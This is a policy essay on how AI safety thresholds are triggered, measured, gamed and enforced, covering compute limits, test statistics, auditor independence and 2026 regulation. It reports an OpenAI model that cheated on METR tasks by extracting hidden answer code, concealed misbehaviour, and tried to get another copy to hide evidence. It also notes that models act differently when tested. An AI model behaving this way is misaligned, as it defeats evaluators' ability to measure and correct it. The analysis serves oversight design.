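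| Incident | After something has gone wrong | Good, once someone has noticed | With difficulty if it harmed outsiders, easily if only staff know |
| Missed or refused test | On the day the test is due | Almost exact | With difficulty, though a token test may satisfy the rule |

Developers measure the computing power used to train a model in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, and they can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP. There is little agreement on the right level. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

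A bigger problem is that developers can now make a model more capable without more training, by having it use more computing power when it answers, for instance to reason for longer or make many attempts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of computing power for answering usually reduces the amount needed for training by about 99%. A model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP of training could then need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Developers can also reduce training compute by up to about 90% by having a new model learn from an existing one, or by 20% to 76% by enlarging a smaller model.

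Pistillo and Villalobos would count these savings towards the limit. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests adding a lower limit, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from using a lot of computing power when answering. It also notes that many of these methods reach a plateau, so a small model can't catch up indefinitely. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that computing power is useful for a first screening but not enough alone. That seems right, because computing power can determine which models must take the tests but is too crude to determine which should be paused.

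Most company policies therefore rely on measured capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve policies, though most describe them in words rather than numbers. A company that does give a number may still lack a test for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that Anthropic defined a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress quite precisely but did not indicate how it would measure one. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The unreached tier is useful because it makes a developer set the next threshold before it has a model that crosses it and a launch date for that model.

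Automatic consequences are best suited to missed tests, because it is easy to verify that a test is late. A rule could bar the release of any model without a completed test, and harder judgments could be reserved for models that have been tested.

### How much warning to leave

The developer in the earlier example might have seen its model's score rise from 52% in March to 64% in June, or 4 points a month. If it tests every three months and needs two months to build safeguards, the score could rise 20 points between one test and the day the safeguards are ready. It should therefore start building them when the score reaches 40%.

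The score itself is also uncertain. The 200 questions are a sample of all those the developer could have asked, and the standard error of a score near 60% is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

A model that could answer exactly 60% of all such questions would therefore usually score between 53% and 67%. Allowing for this error too lowers the warning level to about 33%. The test was also too small to settle the argument over the leaked questions, because the scores with them (64%) and without them (59%) are both within the margin of error around 60%. With 2,000 questions, the margin would shrink from about 7 points to 2.

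This calculation assumes that scores keep rising at the same rate. A new training method could raise a score by 30 points at once, which is one reason to test during training as well as on fixed dates.

### False alarms and misses

Even a good test will fail some safe models and pass some dangerous ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous before anyone tests it. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. For 1,000 such models, the results would be:

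| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 models that fail, 80 (47%) are dangerous, compared with 20 (about 2.4%) of the 830 that pass. More than half of the models that fail are safe, even though the test correctly passes about nine in ten safe models, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

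The $2 billion pause in the earlier example was worthwhile if more than one alarm in five was true. This test easily meets that standard, even though 53% of its alarms are false. If only 1% of models were dangerous, just 7% of alarms would be true, and the pause would not be worthwhile. With these costs, a failed test justifies a pause only if at least 3% of the models taking the test are dangerous. It therefore makes sense to screen models by computing power first and give the expensive test only to those with a reasonable chance of failing it.

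Whether passing the test justifies a release depends on how bad the harm could be. A 2.4% chance of $10 billion in harm is an expected loss of about $240 million, much less than the cost of a pause. But if the harm could exceed $83 billion, even models that pass should be paused. For the worst dangers, a test that misses one dangerous model in five is therefore not enough to justify a release, and the developer needs a better test or other evidence.

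A second test can reduce false alarms. If the developer pauses only when a model fails two independent tests, the number of safe models it pauses falls from 90 to 9. But it catches only 64 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 80. False alarms fall by less if both tests share a flaw, such as using the same leaked questions.

### What a clean result proves

Testers want to know how often a safeguard fails, but they often see no failures at all. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time someone attacks it, the chance of *n* attacks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, a result known as the *rule of three*. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 at that confidence level, they need about 3,000 such trials.

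Even a filter that fails at random only once in 1,000 attempts may not be very reassuring, because someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through.

Most public tests are too small to support such claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight widely used sets of test questions, the largest of which has 2,100. AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests, has 520. A model that gave harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of a perfect score on it. A developer whose model got a perfect score could claim, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 174. Kaur's calculations also show that a clean result can be strong evidence when the harm would be common. For example, 299 clean trials are enough to support a rate below 1 in 100 with the same confidence.

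The trials must also be independent, which they often aren't. Suppose testers write 300 requests and rephrase each of them ten times. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Even with a fairly weak correlation of 0.1 between versions, the 3,000 trials count as only about 1,600 independent ones. In Kaur's view, an expert who makes 100 attempts, adapting each to the model's previous answer, has run one trial.

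Published results often omit the information readers need to check this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers count trials in incompatible ways. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result was a count of tasks that the model could attempt 30 times each. A reported "0%" may not mean zero failures, since 4 failures in 1,000 also round to 0%.

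Medical researchers have the same difficulty when no patient in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, how many patients they studied and for how long. A safety trigger should likewise require AI developers to report the number of independent trials, the number of failures and the effort testers put into each attack. It should also specify in advance what happens after a single failure. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound to about 1 in 630, and getting it back to 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,750 trials in total, with no second failure.

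### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

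The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) normally marks attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. A 40-hour trigger would be met under the last two scoring methods but not under METR's usual one.

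The right scoring method depends on what the trigger is for. Stealing the answer to a task does not show that a model could automate long research projects, but it is a warning if the worry is that the model will get round the restrictions placed on it. Under METR's usual method, a model that cheats more also gets a lower score and so looks less capable. A rule could deal with this by fixing the scoring method in advance, setting a separate limit on cheating, and treating the result as inconclusive if another reasonable method would change the outcome.

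METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. This was probably sensible, but a trigger based only on the time horizon could not have produced that conclusion.

An imprecise measurement matters much less when the model is far from the threshold. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, had a time horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, but it is still under six hours, so the model would clearly fall below a 40-hour trigger.

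### Who has to prove what

METR also gave 95% confidence intervals for two of its GPT-5.6 Sol estimates. Whether the 40-hour trigger applies then depends on who has to prove what, as well as on how METR scores the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Best estimate | 95% interval | Applies if the best estimate decides? | Applies unless the developer shows the figure is below 40? | Applies only if the regulator shows it is above 40? |
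|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 | No | Borderline | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

If the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, wide uncertainty intervals help the developer, so it has a reason to run small, vague tests. Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to pay for more precise tests, because wide intervals make it harder to show that the model is safe. OpenAI accepted this burden voluntarily when it restricted Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level.

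The objection to putting the burden of proof on developers is that they may be unable to meet it. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who begins with no view either way. To persuade this regulator that a model's rate of harm is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 9,200 trials without a harmful result. Showing that the rate is 1 in 20,000 rather than 1 in 10,000 would take about 92,000. For rarer harms, no feasible set of test questions is large enough, and a rule demanding such proof would amount to a ban.

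When a test is inconclusive, requiring safeguards can be better than requiring a pause. Suppose the chance of danger is still 10% after the test, and the expected harm is $1 billion. A $2 billion pause would cost more than it could save. But safeguards that cost $300 million and prevent half the harm would be worthwhile, because they would save $500 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers added safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests of this kind.

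The milder consequence needs a deadline, or a developer could stay in Karnofsky's "grey zone" indefinitely. The rule could specify further tests meant to settle the question and give the developer 60 days to run them. If the developer did not run them, the result would count as a failure. If the answer was still unclear after the tests, the safeguards would stay in place and the regulator would have to look at other evidence, such as trials of how much the model helps real people.

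### Ways to game a threshold

Developers can get a passing result without making a model safer. Some of the ways to do this are dishonest, but a team under pressure could use most of them and still believe it was being reasonable.

| Method | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak testing | Testers spend two days on a model that users will probe for months | Give the same testers a model known to have the ability, and reject the test if they miss it |
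| Redefinition | The company changes "serious help" to "decisive help" after seeing the score | Fix the definition before the test, and report results under the old one too |
| Testing an early version | The developer tests in March and keeps training until June | Test the version that people will use, and test again after more training or new tools |
| Splitting a model | Two models each pass, but together can do the dangerous task | Test the combination, and add up the computing power behind both |
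| Retaking the test | The developer tests several similar versions and reports the one that passes | Register every test in advance and publish all the results |

Kaur calls the known dangerous model in the first row a *positive control*. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never say how often their testers found the dangerous ability in them. If testers catch only 30% of dangerous models instead of 80%, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to 8%.

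A threshold's meaning can change without anyone changing its wording. OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021, which is a fixed baseline. Other companies measure how much a new model adds to the risk from existing ones, so their baseline moves with each new model. Suppose a novice's chance of making a weapon starts at 1% and each new model raises it by a fifth. No single model adds much, but after ten models the chance is above 6%.

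Retaking a failed test is tempting because it looks diligent. In the earlier example, a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing the test. If the developer tests three versions of it and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 49%. A developer may have a good reason to repeat a test, such as faulty software, but it should have to agree on acceptable reasons in advance, as borrowers and lenders do with add-backs.

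These countermeasures work less well if a model behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that this behavior has become more common.

### Have models already crossed the old red lines?

Some people think developers have been gaming thresholds for years by forgetting the old ones. They propose *retroactive if-then commitments*, under which a developer would act as if it had written its commitments several years ago. In 2020, a cautious person might have wanted AI development to pause if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or something close to them. Supporters of the proposal argue that companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed, even if it is debatable whether a model has fully met the old condition.

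Some evidence supports the first part of this. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. A 2020 commitment about deceptive AI would probably have covered this. Expectations have also changed quickly. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky wrote that even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks of the kind he described, but two years later OpenAI rated a model Critical.

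But nobody signed such commitments in 2020, and people who write them now already know what models have done. They can easily choose a line that models have crossed, but they can't easily show that developers would have agreed to it. A line drawn in 2020 may also have been a poor guide to danger. People then could naturally have assumed that a model able to deceive its developers would be extremely capable in other ways. Models now cheat on coding tests, yet METR judges that they can't fully automate AI research. That is a reason both to revise the line and to worry about the models.

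Requiring a pause for any visible deception could also backfire. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR would be more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. A company that had to stop work whenever it found deception would have a reason to look less hard, or to train its models until the signs disappeared.

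The retroactive argument is stronger for commitments that companies actually made in writing, such as Anthropic's original threshold for self-replicating models, which it later reduced to a checkpoint. A developer that changes a threshold this way could be required to test its next few models against the old one and publish the results. If a model crossed the old threshold, the developer would have to explain why that no longer mattered, and outsiders could judge whether the developer had learned something about the danger or just wanted to release the model.

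## Who decides that a test was failed

A consequence can be no more automatic than the decision that triggers it. Suppose a law required the developer in the earlier example to pause its release within an hour of a failed test. If the developer were allowed to exclude the 25 questions that may have leaked, it could count the test as passed, and the one-hour deadline would never start.

### Four possible deciders

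The law could give the decision to the developer, to an auditor that the developer hires and pays, to an auditor that someone else assigns, or to a public body such as a regulator.

| Decider | Access | Skill | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Knows the model best | None, because it bears the cost of a pause | Minutes or hours |
| An auditor it pays | Whatever the contract allows | Often high, but in a narrow field | Weak, because the auditor wants more work | Days or weeks, often fixed by the launch date |
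| An auditor assigned to it | Depends on the law behind the assignment | Much the same, if the assignment matches the auditor's field | Stronger, because the developer cannot replace the auditor | Slower at first, while the auditor learns the developer's systems |
| A public body | Complete, if the law lets it demand access | May struggle to match the companies' pay | No fee at stake, but exposed to political pressure | Varies with its staff and procedures |

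The developer has to decide whether some tests were failed, because nobody else is quick enough. If an alarm goes off because a model in training may have reached the internet, an outside auditor cannot arrive in time. A release can usually wait a few weeks for an outside auditor, and the developer's judgment is also less trustworthy about releases, because it stands to lose more from a pause than from releasing a failed model.

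A rule could therefore let the developer declare at any time that its own model has failed, with immediate effect, but require an outsider to agree before the model passes. The developer would then have to persuade someone with no stake in the launch that the 25 questions should not count.

A public body may be reluctant to fail a model too, just as supervisors in the 1980s were reluctant to close insolvent savings banks.

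### Why auditors want to be invited back

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, the news organisation CalMatters reported. Evaluators had also told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, that they had to be careful because they wanted the companies "to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

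METR does not charge the companies for its evaluations, but it gets access to unreleased models and some free computing power, and it has disclosed that these give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It also works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these disclosures and METR's new conflict-of-interest policy. Not charging a fee removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator, since it can no longer do its work if it loses access.

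An auditor that charges for its work has more to lose by reporting a failure than one that doesn't. Suppose it earns $1 million per audit and hopes to audit ten more of the developer's models. If reporting that the current model failed raises its chance of losing the client from 10% to 50%, it loses an expected $4 million in future fees, four times what it earns from this audit. A contract that pays the same fee for a pass or a fail doesn't remove this incentive, because the developer can hire someone else next time.

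Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence that such a change can work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plants choose and pay the auditors. The safeguards are strict on paper. The regulator can strike off an auditor that cheats, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

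*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system. Plants under the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Because auditors were paid so much less than this, many were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

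The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under the new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, whatever it reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back to the plants without warning and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
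- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched these *back-checks*. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not know that anyone might check their work. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The colleges' readings showed that auditors in Gujarat had made up many of theirs, whereas researchers can argue about why borrowers also cluster just inside their covenant limits.

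Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants that could not replace them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

The new system also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

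The way the regulator responded to violations probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity more than 70% of the time. For readings up to 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Only plants far over the limit therefore had much reason to fear reporting honestly.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the back-checks or the central pool. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised that step. They also warn that the results might fade if back-checkers started to collude with auditors.

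### How far the result carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment supports changing how AI auditors get their work and pay, because the reform it tested got better reports from the same firms. A reform that required evaluators without ties to AI companies might leave nobody to employ, since there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world and many of their staff know people at the companies.

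But pollution is much easier to check. A second team can take a sample from the same pipe and learn whether the first reading was roughly right. AI evaluators may disagree even if they are all honest, as METR's three very different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol show. A back-check could reveal that an auditor had skipped a test or miscounted the results, but it could not settle a disagreement about how to score cheating. An accuracy bonus might make things worse, because two teams can match each other by running the same weak test.

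Kaur's positive controls, models already known to be dangerous, would make a better back-check. A regulator could occasionally give auditors one without telling them and pay a bonus to those who find the danger.

Random assignment would also need adjusting for AI. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat study, and they all measured the same pollutants. A single lottery among AI evaluators could send biologists to test a model's hacking skills, so the regulator would have to hold a separate lottery for each field. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as one surely would at a company with its own research clusters and monitoring software.

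More money is also at stake with AI. In Gujarat, a plant that wanted a false report was dealing with a firm that earned $900 for an audit. An AI developer facing a $2 billion pause could offer an auditor's staff well-paid jobs, and a central pool would not prevent that. Gujarat's regulator could also already close a plant, so better information made that threat more believable, whereas better information about an AI model is less useful if nobody has to act on it.

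### What a bad finding leads to in 2026

Very few of the AI arrangements of 2026 attach a consequence to what an auditor finds.

| Arrangement | Must a developer use an outside auditor? | Must anyone act on a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | No | No |
| California's AB 1405 | No, though auditors will have to register | No, but the state can act against an auditor for misconduct |
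| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year | The audit is compulsory, but published accounts mention no automatic pause |
| White House accord | No, the companies volunteered | No legal duty |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | No, Anthropic volunteered | No legal duty; Anthropic's managers decide |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | No, OpenAI volunteered | No legal duty; the reporting arrangements were still open in October |
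| California's November recommendations | Yes, if they become law | The state could order a shutdown in an emergency |

SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs). A state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for gaining that status and the procedures for losing it. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it a voluntary framework. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

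The law lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest, so it could write rules about repeat business. Each IVO must send the state a yearly report on its methods and funding, but the report need not include its findings about any model. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an approved kind of audit having taken place is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

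AB 1405 regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. From 2029 they must register before they can sell such audits, and anyone may report them for misconduct. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register or refer it to the attorney general. Auditors give their reports to the companies they audit, and the law sets no penalty for a company that gets a bad result.

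The legislature also appears to have weakened one of the independence rules. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The summary of the final version mentions such a bar only during the audit, so an auditor might be able to take a job with a developer soon after passing its model.

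Illinois went further with SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first US law to require outside safety auditors. But NPR reported at the end of September that no law yet required third-party evaluations, so the Illinois audits may not have begun, or may cover something narrower than fresh tests of each model.

People who study audits disagree about how much it helps to require them by law. Bauer-Kahan fears that companies will test their models for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to comply with the law. Both could be right. If the law only requires an audit, companies have reason to buy a cheap one, as happened in Gujarat, so the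 law also has to specify how much work the auditor does and who pays.

The White House accord of 29 September commits OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and each company may choose its own auditor. A company could ignore a damning report without breaking any law, although doing so might embarrass it if the report became public.

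### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei also promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. Such *embedded evaluators* have access much like an employee's, so they should find problems that a short test before release would miss. They may also find problems sooner, while a model is still in training.

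Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm that also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. Accenture's evaluators therefore work for a firm that gains when Anthropic sells more. NPR reported that the two companies' press releases did not address this conflict of interest.

METR had a longer record of this kind of work, including its pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR among the small groups whose support Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking, but notes that nobody had settled how to fund embedded evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to. METR can publish a finding that embarrasses a company, but its judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold had no formal force, and the opposite judgment would have had none either.

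Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, saying that the three had broken its rules on sensitive company information and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator will learn less if staff are unsure what they may tell it. A contract could solve this by stating that employees may disclose any safety information to the evaluator.

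In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for some of these protections. They want evaluators to control what they publish and to have the same access as a company's own safety staff. They also want companies to admit several evaluation groups, which would make it harder for a company to silence a critical one by ending its contract.

### California's proposal to assign auditors

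In November 2026 a panel appointed by Newsom recommended compulsory testing by licensed IVOs. Random Lengths News reports that the testing would cover training, development and release. The IVOs would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would be a large change from AB 1405, under which the auditor reports to the company and a developer can keep a bad result to itself.

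The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or skill. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, contains a similar power. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, would apply that power to verifiers whose work "does not hold up in the field".

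Assignment alone might achieve less than the full Gujarat package. The panel proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, so the panel seems to expect the companies to keep paying. If a developer can still negotiate the fee, an assigned auditor has a reason to please the developer. The state could set the fees in advance, collect the money itself, and hire a second team to repeat some of the tests.

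These are recommendations that the legislature would have to turn into law. The proposed shutdown power is for imminent catastrophic threats, so failing a test would not necessarily stop a model. The state would still need a rule for models that fail a test but put nobody in immediate danger.

### When the test never takes place

A developer can avoid a trigger that applies only to failed tests by not taking the test. Mondaq, which publishes commentary by lawyers, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Mondaq called this a first for a major model. The institute's testing is voluntary, so Anthropic broke no rule.

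Mondaq gives no explanation from Anthropic, and the decision is not evidence that the model was dangerous. The company may have had a practical reason or relied on other tests. But whatever the reason, a rule that depended on a bad result from the institute could not have been triggered.

Gujarat also had plants that filed no audit, even though they risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity. Between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed none in a given year, and some of these claimed to be exempt. The new system did not noticeably raise the number of reports, and even honest auditors cannot help with plants they never visit. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were avoiding audits.

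A developer can also allow a test but leave too little time for it. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days to examine Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Evaluators can also have too little information. METR had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's earlier o3 model, which made the results hard to interpret, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*.

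A trigger should define what counts as a completed test. The rule could require that the tester get 20 business days with the version people will use, along with the information it asked for at the start. The tester, rather than the developer, would certify that it had received both, and the developer could not release the model without that certificate.

The developer would need protection in return, because a slow or understaffed public body could otherwise block a release by never starting the test. If the body had not started within ten business days of receiving access, the developer could ask for another approved tester, and the regulator would assign one.

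## What regulators can order, and what lawmakers propose

A tester's refusal to certify a model will delay its release only if someone has the legal power to enforce that refusal. By December 2026 the European Commission had such a power, and US officials had improvised one from export law. The bills before American lawmakers would replace this improvised power with a written procedure, but most would still let one official decide whether to stop a model.

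### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents and information from a developer. If it still cannot tell whether the developer is complying, or wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

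The Act calls this last step a request, but a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion. The same limit applies to a developer that withholds information or refuses access to its model.

The Commission may talk to the developer before it requests anything. If the developer offers to take steps against a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by a formal decision. The developer could then no longer drop those steps on its own, the way Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

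None of this happens automatically. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides whether to investigate and then whether to request a restriction.

The Commission's powers are weakest over models that developers use internally. The rules cover models placed on the EU market, and the Act exempts earlier research, testing and development. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, also suggest that a model used only for internal work is not on the market if the work is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The boundary is uncertain, because a model that writes most of the code for a product could count as essential to it. But OpenAI's incidents of July and September 2026 involved unreleased models, and the Commission would have had difficulty acting on those before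 any harm was done.

### What California and New York enforce

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model's risks, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes.

SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives some legal force to if-then commitments that used to be voluntary. If the developer in the earlier example had put its January promise into its framework, releasing the failed model in June would have broken the law.

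The law is weaker because the company still writes the framework. For example, the company can change "serious help" to "decisive help" in May, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days, and legally release the model in June.

Developers must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. UA.News reports that California cannot order an immediate shutdown. Both states can punish a developer for breaking its own rules or hiding an incident, but neither has a power designed to stop a dangerous model.

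### How the US government took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government stopped two frontier models without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse and given selected partners the less restricted Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked.

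On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, including those it employed. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the order as covering foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

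The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security, a law and policy journal, judged that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department control exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls applying the law this way unprecedented, because the department was controlling the mere use of a model.

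The department seems to have acted through an *is-informed letter*, a notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told Congress that such letters do not necessarily go through the same review by other agencies as a licence, according to S&P Global. Skipping that review makes the letters fast but removes a check on the official who sends them.

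The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so another developer could not learn from them how to avoid or end a similar order.

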